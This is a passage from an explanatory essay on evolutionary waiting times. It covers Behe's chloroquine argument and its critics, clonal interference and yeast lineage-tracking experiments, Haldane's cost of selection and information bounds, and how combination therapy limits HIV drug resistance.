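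This m-fold reduction requires routes that are separate from the first mutation onwards. Alternatives for the second mutation alone shorten the wait less. Durrett and Schmidt note that a stretch of 1,000 DNA letters will probably contain at most one place where seven letters already match a given eight-letter word. But human binding sites can lie anywhere in a region of 10,000 to a million letters, and a million letters would contain about 370 such places. If a change at any of them would suffice, the second mutation becomes 370 times as likely. In the two-mutation formula, the wait is inversely proportional to the square root of the second mutation's rate, so it falls only about 19-fold, from 216 million years to about 11 million.

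### Seven letters out of eight

A trait's target size depends on how exact the match has to be. In *Waiting for Regulatory Sequences to Appear*, Durrett and Schmidt (2007) calculated how long a given DNA word would take to appear somewhere in a stretch of 1,000 letters in a human population. They assumed the word would be useful enough to spread once it appeared.

| What the stretch must acquire | Average wait |
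|---|---|
| An exact six-letter word | 100,000 years |
| An exact eight-letter word, where seven letters already match | 375,000 years |
| An exact eight-letter word, with no such near match | 650 million years |
| Any word that matches at least seven of the eight letters | 60,000 years |

There are 65,536 possible eight-letter words. One of them matches the target exactly, and 25 match it in at least seven letters. Accepting one wrong letter therefore makes the target 25 times as large, but the wait falls by a factor of about 10,000 compared with the third row, because the larger target is also closer to sequences the population already has. A random stretch of 1,000 letters contains about four places that match in six letters, and one mutation at any of them can complete a seven-letter match. If the stretch has no seven-letter match to start from, an exact word needs at least two mutations,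 and the first brings no benefit.

An earlier simulation by Jonathon Stone and Gregory Wray had estimated a wait of only 5,950 years for a six-letter word. They treated a million people as a million independent searches. But two people's DNA differs at only about one letter in 1,000 because they share ancestors, so most of those searches start from the same sequence. Durrett and Schmidt also thought a million was far too high for the human effective population size.

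### Chloroquine resistance and the figure of 1 in 10²⁰

Michael Behe is a biochemist and an advocate of intelligent design, the view that some features of life require a designer. In his 2007 book *The Edge of Evolution*, he used the malaria parasite *Plasmodium falciparum* to argue that adaptations needing two mutations are mostly out of reach for large animals. The parasite became resistant to the drug chloroquine only a few times, and Behe took this rarity as a measure of how unlikely a double mutation is.

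The argument starts from a 2004 estimate by the malaria specialist Nicholas White. An infected person carries about a trillion parasites, about a billion people are infected, and resistance has arisen independently fewer than ten times in fifty years. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by ten gives one origin of resistance per 10²⁰ parasites.

Critics object that this is a rough estimate of how often resistance arose and spread, not of how often the mutations occurred. In a comment on Sandwalk, the biochemist Larry Moran's blog, the biologist Nick Matzke explains that researchers can detect only resistant strains that escaped early loss and became widespread. Once one strain is spreading through a region, later mutants there have little chance of being noticed. Resistance could therefore arise many times for each origin that researchers count.

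Behe nevertheless has a good reason to think that chloroquine resistance is difficult to evolve. Resistance to another malaria drug, atovaquone, needs only one mutation and appears in about one patient in three. In a 2014 open letter, which Sandwalk reproduces, Behe argued that atovaquone resistance would have arisen about a billion times if doctors had used that drug as widely as chloroquine. Resistance to either drug could arise and then fail to spread, so failure to spread doesn't by itself explain such a large difference between them.

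### Two mutations or more

Behe then treats 1 in 10²⁰ as the odds of a double mutation, but by his own numbers two mutations cannot account for all of it. He put the rate of each mutation at about 10⁻⁸ per parasite, so both would occur together in about one parasite in 10¹⁶. A billion patients with a trillion parasites each would then produce the double mutant about 100,000 times, yet researchers found fewer than ten origins. In the 2014 letter, Behe attributed a factor of only about 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ of the 10²⁰ to the two mutations. The rest must come from other causes, such as further mutations or the loss of resistant parasites before they reach another host.

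Moran estimated that the pair would arise in about one infected person in a million if the mutations occurred one after the other and neither was harmful. The calculation follows the descendants of a single mutant cell and leaves out the many single mutants that arise later in the infection, so it probably underestimates how often the pair arises. Even at that rate, a billion infections would produce the pair about a thousand times. Moran concluded that further required mutations and the difficulty of reaching a new host could explain why resistance is rare, without requiring mutations to occur simultaneously.

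Moran drew on laboratory measurements of how many mutations the resistance protein needs. This protein, PfCRT, sits in the membrane of the compartment where chloroquine accumulates, and its resistant forms carry the drug out. In *Diverse mutational pathways converge on saturable chloroquine transport via the malaria parasite’s chloroquine resistance transporter* (2014), Summers, Dave and colleagues placed more than 100 variants of PfCRT in frog egg cells and measured how much chloroquine each transported.

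They found that significant transport required at least two mutations. One had to replace the amino acid at position 76, and the other had to change either position 75 or position 326. Mutations at 76 and 75 produced about 19 percent of the transport of the full resistant form from Southeast Asia. Mutations at 76 and 326 produced about 45 percent of the transport of a form from Ecuador. As few as four mutations were enough for full activity, and resistant strains in the field carry between four and ten. The order also mattered, because some mutations reduced transport unless others were already present.

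These results support Behe's view that one mutation is not enough, but they do not support the pair his argument relied on. He had treated changes at positions 76 and 220 as essential. In the frog cells, the protein with only those two changes transported no significant amount of chloroquine. A critic quoted in Freethought Blogs' *quote mined by casey luskin* (2014) had also pointed out that some resistant strains lack the change at 220.

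The experiment measured transport in frog egg cells, not survival in parasites, so it could not test Behe's suggestion that one of the required mutations is strongly harmful by itself. Some evidence supports this suggestion, because in parasites the change at position 76 appears to be neither sufficient for resistance nor accessible as a first step. Resistance also involves more than one gene. *Chloroquine resistance evolution in Plasmodium falciparum is mediated by the putative amino acid transporter AAT1* describes a variant of a second transporter that rose from 0 to 97 percent of Gambian parasites between 1984 and 2014, alongside the change at position 76. The figure of 1 in 10²⁰ therefore reflects several mutations and their selection and spread, so it does not directly give the odds of a double mutation.

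### From parasites to people

In his last step, Behe applied the figure to other species, writing that humans would have to wait "a hundred million times ten million years" for a mutation like this one. Durrett and Schmidt replied that this is about five million times their estimate of 216 million years, and that Behe had ignored the difference in mutation rates between humans and the parasite.

He had also estimated the chance of at least one such event across all mammals at about 1 in 100, assuming 5,000 species, each with a million members and a new generation every year for 200 million years. This calculation leaves out stochastic tunnelling because it gives every birth the same one-in-10²⁰ chance, whether or not an earlier mutation has made success more likely.

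Durrett and Schmidt included this effect. For a population with a million copies of the DNA and mutation rates of 10⁻⁹, they calculated that one chosen pair of mutations would take an average of 31.6 million generations to appear in one species. At that rate, 5,000 species would produce their pairs about 30,000 times in 200 million years. A strongly harmful first mutation would greatly reduce this number, as Behe's argument requires. But if the first mutation had a 1 percent disadvantage, the same theory still predicts about 100 occurrences, 10,000 times as many as Behe's estimate. These totals include pairs that arise and then disappear by chance.

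*Waiting Longer for Two Mutations* (Behe 2009), a letter to *Genetics*, maintained that 1 in 10²⁰ was an observed statistic, not an estimate from a model. Behe also objected to the mutation rate that Durrett and Schmidt used for the first mutation. In their human example, any change to a ten-letter binding site would disable it, whereas chloroquine resistance needs particular changes. A particular change is 30 times rarer in their model, and using that rate for the first mutation as well would lengthen the human wait from 162 million years to almost 5 billion.

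The correction is reasonable for an adaptation that needs two exact changes, but it does not apply to the binding-site example, where the first mutation can occur in many ways. Behe's appeal to observation is weaker. For malaria parasites under chloroquine, an observed frequency is better evidence than a model, but applying that frequency to mammals requires assumptions about their population sizes, mutation rates and intermediate types, which amount to a model.

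Durrett and Schmidt answered that the wait depends on target size. If any of k pairs of mutations would do, the average wait is k times shorter, so they concluded that double mutations could easily have produced many changes in the human genome since the split from chimpanzees. They limited this claim to cases where the first mutation is neutral or mildly harmful. In their original paper, they had accepted that one coordinated pair, chosen in advance, is very unlikely to arise in humans within a reasonable time.

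*The waiting time problem in a model hominin population* cites waits of more than 100 million years, calculated by Behe's critics, as evidence that waiting times can be prohibitive. The two sides largely agree that the wait for a specific pair of mutations is very long in a small population. They disagree about how often evolution needed a specific pair. For most traits, biologists can't answer that because they don't know how many other mutations would have worked, including those that never occurred.

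### Several genes at once

A later version of the argument concerns several genes that must all change. *On the waiting time until coordinated mutations get fixed in regulatory sequences* (Hössjer, Bechly and Gauger, 2021) models a population in which each of m genes needs a new binding site within its own stretch of about 1,000 letters. The wait ends when every individual has a suitable site at all m genes.

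The model allows for more than a single named pair. Each gene can have several acceptable sites, a site can work with a few wrong letters, and later mutations can destroy existing sites. For one gene, the rate of success is the number of near matches in the stretch, times the rate at which a given near match acquires its missing letter in the population, times the chance that this mutation takes over. A larger target, whether from more acceptable sites or a longer stretch, therefore shortens the wait.

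With several genes, the wait depends mostly on whether a population keeps the sites it already has. Hössjer and colleagues found that the wait grows exponentially with the number of genes if the sites are neutral and mutations can destroy them, because all the sites must be present at once. A random stretch of about 1,000 letters has roughly a 1.5 percent chance of containing a given exact eight-letter word. The chance that three stretches all contain their words is only about four in a million.

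*A model shows that adaptation can be difficult without natural selection*, a post on The Panda's Thumb, a blog that defends evolutionary biology, accepts that the mathematics of Hössjer and colleagues is serious but disputes its relevance. In the cases that most interest them, a sequence brings no benefit until it matches the target, so selection cannot help it get closer. The post calls the resulting waits implausible, longer than the life of the universe. It also cites an earlier reply by Mikkel Rasmussen, who gave real examples of regulatory sequences that evolved because partial matches were already useful.

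This criticism applies to the neutral cases but not to everything the model can represent. Hössjer and colleagues allow selection to favour individuals as they acquire each complete site, and they can count a site with a few wrong letters as complete. The model leaves out gradual benefit, in which a poor match helps a little and a better one helps more. The exponential result is correct under its assumptions, but it describes the evolution of a particular group of genes only if the intermediate stages were useless, which the model cannot determine.

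### When many changes can proceed in parallel

The opposite assumption produces very short waits. In 2010 the mathematician Herbert Wilf and the geneticist Warren Ewens considered a species that must improve 20,000 genes, each with a 1-in-40 chance of finding a suitable variant in any round. If all the genes had to succeed in the same round, the expected number of rounds would be 40 to the power of 20,000, which has more than 32,000 digits. If the species keeps each improvement while the other genes continue to vary, it needs about 390 rounds, according to the biologist Jerry Coyne's *There's plenty of time for evolution* (Why Evolution Is True, 2010).

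The smaller number follows because each round leaves 39 out of every 40 unfinished genes unfinished, so 391 rounds reduce 20,000 genes to about one. If L is the number of genes and 1/K is each gene's chance of success per round, the number of rounds grows as K log L when the species keeps each success, and as K^L when all the genes must succeed in the same round.

Wilf and Ewens's result requires every change to be useful by itself, whatever has happened at the other genes. If two changes help only in combination, selection does not preserve the first before the second appears, and the calculation does not apply. The calculation also assumes that a useful variant always survives once it appears, but Coyne points out that drift would eliminate some. He describes a round as roughly the time a useful mutation takes to spread, so a round is not the same as a generation.

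Most of the disagreement over waiting times comes from these assumptions. A population can accumulate thousands of mutations that each help on their own in a few hundred rounds of selection, but it may never acquire three that are useless unless all three are present. The number of mutations separating two species is therefore of little use for estimating how long the change took, unless we also know which of them helped on their own.

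### Convergence in function and in mechanism

Target size also affects how often separate lineages acquire the same trait by the same route. If m equally likely routes lead to a function, two populations that both acquire it will use the same route with probability 1/m. With 1,000 routes, that probability is only 1 in 1,000 even if every population acquires the function, so a convergent trait can be predictable even when the mutations that produce it are not.

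Chloroquine resistance falls between these extremes. Summers and colleagues found that all the resistant forms shared a change at position 76 but differed in their other mutations. The target at position 76 was fairly large. When they tried every possible amino acid there in the Southeast Asian form, only proline and the three positively charged ones, including the original, prevented chloroquine transport. The two main routes were mostly incompatible. Adding the characteristic mutation of one route to a protein from the other reduced transport, although one hybrid with several mutations transported about a fifth more chloroquine than the Southeast Asian form.

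Other adaptations can be reached by fewer routes. Roy (2009), in *Probing Evolutionary Repeatability*, discusses five mutations in one *E. coli* gene that together provide strong resistance to the antibiotic cefotaxime. The mutations could occur in 120 different orders, but measurements of the intermediate types showed that selection greatly restricts which of these types a population can pass through. In such cases, separate populations are likely to evolve similar mechanisms as well as similar functions.

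How often a trait evolves is therefore ambiguous evidence of how useful it is. A trait that evolves repeatedly may give a large advantage, or a small one that many different mutations can provide. A trait that never appears may be useless, or it may be useful but depend on one rare combination of mutations.

Larger populations do not always make the outcome more predictable either. In Ochs and Desai's competition between an immediate improvement and a better pair of mutations, the pair is least likely to win at intermediate population sizes. With the rates and advantages of the earlier example, the chance that two separate populations end up with the same improvement is about 69 percent in populations of ten, 50 percent at 100, 59 percent at 250 and at least 98 percent at a million. The chance must also fall back to 50 percent somewhere between 250 and a million, because the pair goes from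 usually losing to almost always winning and must pass through even odds.

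## Clonal interference: why generations become the limit when mutations are plentiful

A large population finds useful mutations sooner than a small one, but without recombination it cannot keep them all. Ronald Fisher in 1930 and Hermann Muller in 1932 explained why. Suppose two useful mutations, A and B, arise in different bacteria. Bacteria that only copy themselves cannot combine the two, so the descendants of the two cells compete. If one lineage takes over, the other disappears along with its mutation. The population can end up with both only if B arises again among the carriers of A, or A among the carriers of B. Geneticists call this competition clonal interference. Fisher and Muller saw it as a reason for sexual reproduction, since two parents can pass both mutations to one child.

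Useful mutations interfere when new ones establish before earlier ones have spread. If U covers all the useful mutations available, not one particular mutation, this happens in the model of Desai and Fisher when

NU > 1/ln(Ns).

Stronger selection hardly changes this threshold, because mutations then establish more often but also spread faster. With s = 0.01 and U = 10⁻⁵, interference begins at about 20,000 individuals. Many populations of viruses, bacteria and yeast are far larger than that.

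### Two speed laws

Below the threshold, mutations spread one after another. They establish at a rate of NUs per generation and each raises fitness by s, so average fitness rises at a speed of

v ≈ NUs² per generation.

Doubling the population then doubles the speed.

Above the threshold, the population always contains individuals with different numbers of useful mutations. Most are close to the average and a few are several mutations ahead. Desai and Fisher call these few the nose of the distribution and write its lead over the average as q mutations, or qs in fitness. In the long run, only mutations that arise at the nose matter, because a useful mutation in an average individual founds a lineage that is still behind the leaders, whose descendants will eventually replace it.

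How fast average fitness rises depends on how fast the leading class takes over. That class starts with about 1/(qs) members. Its growth rate falls from qs to zero as the average catches up, so the rate averages about qs/2, and the class takes 2 ln(Nqs)/(qs) generations to make up most of the population. Average fitness rises by qs in that time, so its rate of increase is v ≈ (qs)²/(2 ln(Nqs)).

The nose, meanwhile, advances by s each time the leaders produce a successful mutant. They need about ln(s/U)/(qs) generations to become numerous enough to do so, which gives v ≈ qs²/ln(s/U). If the nose moves faster than the average, the lead grows, and the average speeds up until it keeps pace. The two speeds are equal when the lead is about 2 ln(Ns)/ln(s/U) mutations. Desai and Fisher's more careful calculation allows for the slightly slower growth of the class that produces the new mutants, and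 gives

v ≈ s² [2 ln(Ns) − ln(s/U)] / [ln(s/U)]².

This formula applies when the lead is at least about two mutations. It agreed well with their computer simulations, though it slightly underestimated the speed. Population size now appears only inside a logarithm.

The table shows the average number of generations per useful mutation gained, for s = 0.01 and U = 10⁻⁵. For the two smallest populations, the last column uses a formula for the range between the two laws. In that formula, the interval is roughly the wait for a mutation plus the time the mutation takes to spread.

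| Population size N | New useful mutations per generation (NU) | Generations per mutation gained, without interference | Generations per mutation gained, with interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 0.01 | 10,000 | 10,200 |
| 10⁴ | 0.1 | 1,000 | 1,460 |
| 10⁵ | 1 | 100 | 690 |
| 10⁷ | 100 | 1 | 300 |
| 10⁹ | 10,000 | 0.01 | 190 |

Raising the population from 10⁷ to 10⁹ increases the speed of adaptation about 1.6 times, from 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 5.3 × 10⁻⁵ per generation, whereas the first law would predict a hundredfold increase. Shortening each generation by a little over a third would speed up adaptation as much in calendar time. In a population this large, the number of generations therefore limits adaptation far more than the number of individuals does.

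In populations this large, almost all useful mutations disappear, even among those that escape early loss. Among ten million individuals, about one mutation per generation would establish if it had no competitors, but only one in 300 of these lasts. Among a billion individuals, about one in 19,000 such mutations lasts.

The mutation rate and the population size no longer have the same effect. In the population of ten million, a tenfold higher mutation rate makes adaptation about 2.6 times as fast, while a tenfold larger population makes it only 1.3 times as fast, though both produce the same number of new mutations. A higher mutation rate helps the few individuals at the nose produce the next mutant sooner, whereas a larger population mainly adds individuals whose descendants will die out. The size of each advantage, s, matters more than either, and doubling it makes adaptation about 3.4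 times as fast.

Interference also means that improvement in one module, a part of an organism that improves through its own mutations, can slow improvement in another. *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms* applies the second speed law to organisms made of such modules. If mutations in two modules are equally useful, each module's share of the total gain equals its share of the useful mutations, so a module with a larger target size improves faster. Much of its extra gain comes at the expense of the other module, because the total speed hardly rises with mutation supply.

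### Mutations of different sizes

Desai and Fisher's main model gives every useful mutation the same advantage. In 1998, Philip Gerrish and Richard Lenski had instead analyzed mutations with different advantages. Suppose a mutation with a 2 percent advantage is spreading when another, with a 5 percent advantage, arises in an individual that lacks the first. The second overtakes the first, unless a still better one overtakes it. In Gerrish and Lenski's analysis, the eventual winner takes over the whole population and the process starts again. Larger populations produce winners with larger advantages but lose more of the mutations with smaller advantages, so the speed of adaptation rises less than in proportion to NU.

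This analysis leaves out further mutations in a lineage that is already spreading. A carrier of the 2 percent mutation may acquire another worth 4 percent, and the two together then outcompete the 5 percent mutation. Desai and Fisher argue that any population large enough for single mutations to compete is also large enough to produce such double mutants routinely. Their main model, however, leaves out differences in strength, because it gives every mutation the same benefit.

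When they combined the two effects, they found that mutations in a fairly narrow range of sizes usually account for most of the adaptation. Smaller mutations lose to these, and larger ones are too rare to matter. If mutations become rarer very quickly as their size increases, a higher mutation rate shifts this range towards smaller mutations, because several small ones together can beat a large one. Gerrish and Lenski's approach instead predicts a shift towards larger mutations. If large mutations stay fairly common, a few of them dominate and the two approaches give similar answers.

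The figure of 1.6 therefore depends on the assumption of equal advantages. If the rate of useful mutations of size s instead falls off only as e^(−√(s/0.01)), very large ones remain possible. In Desai and Fisher's formula for this case, the speed of adaptation grows roughly as the cube of ln(0.01N), so a hundredfold increase in population, from 10⁷ to 10⁹ individuals, makes adaptation only about 2.7 times as fast.

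### Experiments with bacteria and yeast

In 1999 Arjan de Visser and colleagues reported that a greater mutation supply brought diminishing returns in asexual *E. coli*. *Recombination Speeds Adaptation by Reducing Competition between Beneficial Mutations*, another study of *E. coli*, found direct signs of competition between such mutations. Mutations in the gene *spoT* gave an advantage of about 9.4 percent over the ancestor, but a much smaller one over other bacteria living in the same population at the same time, which must have had useful mutations of their own. Sequencing also found five *spoT* mutations in the lines with a high mutation rate and only one in the 16 lines with a low rate. This pattern is expected if strong competition favours mutations with large effects, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

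Desai, Fisher and Murray (2007), in *The Speed of Evolution and Maintenance of Variation in Asexual Populations*, tested the logarithmic law on asexual budding yeast. They found that several mutations of moderate effect accumulated together, as the law assumes, rather than one at a time. Desai and Fisher put the lead at never much more than four mutations in the experiments they compared with their theory.

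Most competing lineages never become common enough for ordinary sequencing to detect. Levy, Blundell and colleagues (2015), in *Quantitative evolutionary dynamics using high-resolution lineage tracking*, tracked them by inserting about 500,000 different DNA barcodes, each a random sequence of 20 letters, into yeast cells descended from a single ancestor. Every descendant of a cell inherits its barcode, so counting barcodes shows how common each lineage is. The researchers grew two copies of this population separately for about 168 generations with little glucose. They diluted each copy 250-fold every eight generations or so, which left about 70 million cells. A lineage that grew faster than chance could explain had acquired a useful mutation, and the researchers estimated the size of the advantage from the lineage's growth rate.

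By generation 112, about 25,000 mutations with advantages above 2 percent had become established in the first population. Some 20,000 of them had advantages of 2 to 5 percent, and these produced most of the early rise in average fitness. About 5,000 mutations with larger advantages, many near 10 percent, then began to overtake them. By generation 112, roughly 100 of the best mutations accounted for the continuing rise, and by generation 132 the lineages with small advantages had shrunk to a small fraction of the population.

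A new mutation had limited time to spread. By generation 112, average fitness was more than 5 percent above the ancestor's, so a mutation worth 5 percent no longer gave a cell of the original type any advantage over the rest of the population. Weaker mutations had even less time, and those worth less than 2 percent almost never became established. Mutation supply was not the obstacle, because some 70 new mutations worth more than 5 percent arose in every generation, even just after a dilution. Such mutations could occur at about 5,000 DNA letters and arose about once per million cells per generation.

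The two populations adapted in much the same way for about 80 generations, because the effects of thousands of small mutations average out. They then diverged, because the best mutations were rare and chance determined when each became established. The experiment is strong evidence that interference is widespread, but it does not test how the speed of adaptation depends on population size, because both populations were the same size. Both also descended from a single recent ancestor, and Desai and Fisher calculate that such a population adapts more slowly until it builds up its full range of variation.

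Later work on yeast supports the picture of a moving distribution. *High-resolution lineage tracking reveals traveling wave of adaptation in laboratory yeast* (Nguyen Ba, Cvijović and colleagues, 2019) reports that many competing lineages advance together as a travelling wave. The method adds new barcodes as the population evolves. A 2018 *Meeting Report* on yeast research describes an early result from it, that a less fit lineage can jump to the front by acquiring one mutation with a large benefit. Desai and Fisher's model rules this out because it assumes that all beneficial mutations have the same effect, so each one moves a lineage forward by a single step.

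### Haldane's cost of selection

Recombination can bring together useful mutations that arose in different lineages, but only a limited number can spread at once. In Wilf and Ewens's calculation, 20,000 genes improve in about 390 rounds because they improve in parallel. Haldane had argued in *The Cost of Natural Selection* (1957) that a species cannot improve so many genes at once. For one variant to replace another, carriers of the old variant must die early or have fewer offspring, and a species can lose only so many members each generation.

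A simple case shows how the cost adds up. Suppose the useful variant has frequency p and everyone else leaves a fraction s fewer offspring. Selection then removes a fraction s(1 − p) of the population each generation, and p rises by about sp(1 − p). The loss per unit of increase is 1/p. Added up over the whole spread from a starting frequency of p₀, the cost is

ln(1/p₀) times the population size.

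The selection coefficient cancels because weaker selection removes fewer individuals per generation but takes more generations. For a variant that starts at one in a million, selection must remove a total of 13.8 times the population size. If it can remove 10 percent of the population each generation, the replacement takes about 138 generations. Haldane considered organisms with two copies of each gene, in which replacement can require removing more individuals, especially if one copy of the useful variant has little effect. He settled on a typical total of 30 times the population size, or one replacement every 300 generations at the same 10 percent.

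Later geneticists disputed several of Haldane's assumptions. He treated deaths from selection as additional to other deaths, but many species produce far more offspring than can survive, so most die anyway and selection affects only which ones. He also assumed that each gene replacement requires its own deaths. In 1968 John Maynard Smith argued that one death can contribute to many replacements if the individuals with the fewest useful variants are the ones that die. Ewens objected that the usual calculation compares the population with an ideal individual that has every useful variant, when no such individual exists while many of the variants are rare.

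These objections undermine the figure of 300 generations more than the idea of a limit. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) point out in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* that an individual in a population of constant size cannot have fewer than zero offspring or more than its species can produce. This limits differences in fitness, and therefore how much selection can change a population in one generation.

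### The information gained per generation

In 1961 Motoo Kimura expressed this limit in bits of information. *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* describes him as one of the first geneticists to treat selection as gathering information about the environment. If selection ensures that a position in the DNA holds one particular letter when it could otherwise hold any of the four, it adds two bits. A slight bias towards the useful letter adds a fraction of a bit.

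Hledík and colleagues extend this idea to whole populations by comparing the outcomes that are likely under selection with those that are likely under drift and mutation alone. If ψ is the probability of an outcome with selection and φ its probability without, the information is the sum of ψ log₂(ψ/φ) over all outcomes. They prove that it can grow in each generation by at most

kNC bits.

Here C is the cost of selection, which they define as the population average of w log₂ w, where w is an individual's fitness relative to the average. When selection is weak, C is approximately the variance in relative fitness divided by 2 ln 2. The factor k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents.

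Kimura's limit was stricter by a factor of about N, because it allowed a gain of only about C bits per generation. If the fittest individuals leave 11 percent more offspring than the average, C is at most 0.15 bits, regardless of population size. Kimura's calculation left out drift and in effect required selection to guarantee its result, which is an inefficient way to gain information.

In a population of 100, drift alone gives a new mutation a 1 percent chance of fixation. Selection could make fixation certain by letting only carriers reproduce. That adds 6.6 bits of information (log₂ 100) at a selection cost of 6.6, or one bit per unit of cost. If selection only doubles the chance of fixation to 2 percent, which takes an advantage of about 0.8 percent, it adds about 0.0056 bits at a total cost of about 0.000057, or about 98 bits per unit of cost. Strong selection is less efficient because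 much of its cost goes into making the mutation spread faster, which does not affect the final outcome.

Thousands of weakly selected genes can add up, even though each contributes almost nothing. With an effective population size of 10,000, sexual reproduction and a cost of 0.03 bits, the new bound allows 600 bits per generation. Over a million generations, that is 600 million bits, enough to specify a tenth of the human genome, whereas the older limit would allow only 30,000. Hledík and colleagues do not think selection in human ancestors came close to the higher figure, since some of it was probably strong and changing conditions could have reversed earlier gains. Their result removes a supposed obstacle to fast evolution, but it isn't an estimate of how fast evolution usually goes.

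### Why recombination matters for the bound

Recombination at most doubles the bound in the formula, by raising k from 1 to 2. Its larger effect is to bring a population closer to the bound. Useful variants of different genes first appear in different individuals, so each tends to occur without the others. *Limits to the rate of adaptive substitution in sexual populations* explains that recombination brings these variants together in the same individuals, so each can spread largely according to its own effect on fitness. Frequent recombination can prevent a population from crossing a fitness valley, but it helps here because every mutation is useful by itself.

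Without recombination, selection acts on whole lineages, and most differences in fitness produce no lasting gain. In the earlier example of ten million asexual individuals, the variance in fitness would allow about 240 bits per generation under the new bound. The population actually gains one mutation every 300 generations, or less than 0.01 bits per generation if each mutation specifies one DNA letter. With a billion individuals, the bound rises about 160-fold, but the actual gain rises only 1.6-fold.

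Recombination also helps a population keep the information it has gained, which new mutations constantly erode. Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 freely recombining genes, each under very weak selection. The population maintained about 88 bits, less than a tenth of a bit per gene, at a cost of selection of only 0.0012 bits per generation. In larger simulations with 10,000 genes, populations without recombination maintained less information at any given cost.

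An asexual population can maintain only a limited amount of genetic information, however strong selection is. Hledík and colleagues cite a result by Chris Watkins that puts the limit on the order of ln(N)/μ bits, where N is the population size and μ is the mutation rate per gene or DNA position. Increasing the population from ten thousand to a hundred million only doubles this limit.

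## Why viruses and bacteria adapt so fast, and what still limits them

Clonal interference slows a large population that needs many improvements, but a pathogen exposed to a drug may need only one. Large populations produce single mutations almost at once, and viruses and bacteria also have very short generations. The best-measured case is HIV, the virus that causes AIDS.

### Single mutations in HIV

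In *HIV-1 dynamics in vivo* (1996), Alan Perelson and colleagues analysed virus levels in five people with HIV after treatment with a drug that stops new virus particles from maturing. They estimated that the virus had been producing about 10 billion particles a day in each person. One viral generation, from the release of a particle to the release of new particles by the cell it infects, took about 2.6 days. HIV therefore goes through about 140 generations a year, as many as humans do in 3,500 years.

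Most HIV particles never infect a cell, so the number of newly infected cells is the better measure of how many viruses reproduce. Perelson and Ribeiro (2013), in *Modeling the within-host dynamics of HIV infection*, give an estimate of 100 million newly infected cells a day in a chronically infected patient. In each cell, the virus copies its RNA genome into DNA and makes about three errors per 100,000 letters, about two-thirds of which replace one letter with another. The genome has almost 10,000 letters, so about one copy in five contains a replacement.

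A given letter therefore changes into one particular other letter about seven times in a million copies. With 100 million copies a day, each possible one-letter change arises in about 670 cells every day. Durrett and Schmidt estimated the wait for one such change in humans at 375,000 years.

Some published figures are higher because they are based on counts of virus particles. *Dynamics of HIV-1 Quasispecies during Antiviral Treatment Dissected Using Ultra-Deep Pyrosequencing* estimates that each letter of the HIV genome mutates about 100,000 times a day in one patient, but most of the genomes counted leave no descendants.

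The virologist John Coffin had concluded in *HIV population dynamics in vivo* (1995) that the number of replication cycles in one person contributes even more to HIV's diversity than the virus's error rate does. He also argued that doctors must expect resistant viruses to exist before treatment starts. The sequencing study supports this, because it found a resistance mutation at position 184 of the genome-copying enzyme in four of five untreated patients. This and a few similar mutations were present in 0.02 to 0.12 percent of viruses. The study did not detect some other resistance mutations, possibly because they were too rare.

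### Why single drugs failed and combinations mostly held

For many of the early HIV drugs, a single mutation is enough to make the virus strongly resistant. When doctors prescribed these drugs one at a time, resistance evolved in nearly all patients within six months and sometimes within weeks, according to *Understanding patterns of HIV multi-drug resistance* (Feder, Harper and colleagues, 2021). In 1995, doctors began to combine three drugs that were chemically different enough that no single mutation gave resistance to all of them, and a fully resistant virus needed at least three mutations.

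The table shows how rare such a virus is if resistance to each drug needs one particular one-letter change.

| Resistance mutations needed | Cells per day that acquire all of them in one round of copying | Infected cells that already carry all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 670 | 13,000 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.00000003 | 0.0002 |

At the rate in the middle column, a triple mutant would arise in one round of copying about once in 92,000 years per patient. In the last column, the mutations can accumulate one by one. Without the drug, a resistance mutation usually puts the virus at some disadvantage, and its frequency settles where new mutants replace those that selection removes. That frequency is the mutation rate divided by the disadvantage. *Standing Genetic Variation and the Evolution of Drug Resistance in HIV* (Pennings, 2012) uses a disadvantage of 5 percent, taken from earlier work.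 At that value, about one virus in 7,500 carries a given resistance mutation, and if the mutations act independently, about one in 420 billion carries all three. With 100 million infected cells, roughly one patient in 4,000 would have a triple mutant at the start of treatment.

This result depends strongly on the disadvantage. The 2007 model in *Optimal Timing and Duration of Induction Therapy for HIV-1 Infection* assumes deliberately unfavourable values and gives triple mutants a frequency of about one in a billion, which is enough for them to exist before treatment. Under milder assumptions, triple mutants generally do not exist before treatment.

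The drugs have to be given together. If a patient takes each drug until it fails and then switches to the next, the virus needs only one new mutation at a time, and selection spreads each mutation before the patient starts the next drug. If the patient takes all three drugs at once, a virus that resists only one of them should still decline, because the other two keep each infected cell from infecting more than one other cell on average. To resist all three, the virus must cross a fitness valley with two harmful intermediate steps.

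In patients, the valley is shallower than this. In one trial that Feder and colleagues reanalysed, 327 people took a three-drug combination for two years, and 79 of them developed resistant virus. The virus resisted only one drug in about half of these cases, and all three in only eight. The mutations also seemed to arise in a consistent order, starting with resistance to the drug lamivudine. Viruses resistant to a single drug can evidently spread during triple therapy. Feder and colleagues consider two explanations, that drug levels fall between doses or that some drugs reach certain parts of the body poorly. Either way, a virus with one mutation may at times face only the drug it resists.

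Pennings proposes that drug combinations work partly because they shrink the viral population, so fewer mutations arise. Combinations also lower the chance that a resistant virus founds a lasting lineage. She estimated that a virus resistant to nevirapine infects 1.54 new cells per infected cell during treatment with that drug alone, but a virus resistant to one drug infects only 1.017 during triple therapy. By Haldane's equation, the chance of founding a lasting lineage falls from about 60 percent to about 3 percent. Her estimates rest on assumptions about population size, but they explain how a third drug can help even when one mutation is enough to escape.

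*The clarifying role of time series data* estimates that the yearly chance of a treated patient's virus evolving resistance fell from more than 80 percent in the early 1990s to less than 10 percent in the early 2010s.

### HIV's effective population size

The calculations so far use the total number of infected cells. If every infected cell counted equally, a resistance mutation should spread from hundreds of independent origins at once. *A spatio-temporal assessment of simian/human immunodeficiency virus (SHIV) evolution*, a study of a related laboratory virus, did not find this. But estimates from ordinary genetic diversity put the effective population size at only about 1,000, which is too small to explain why several resistance mutations often spread together.

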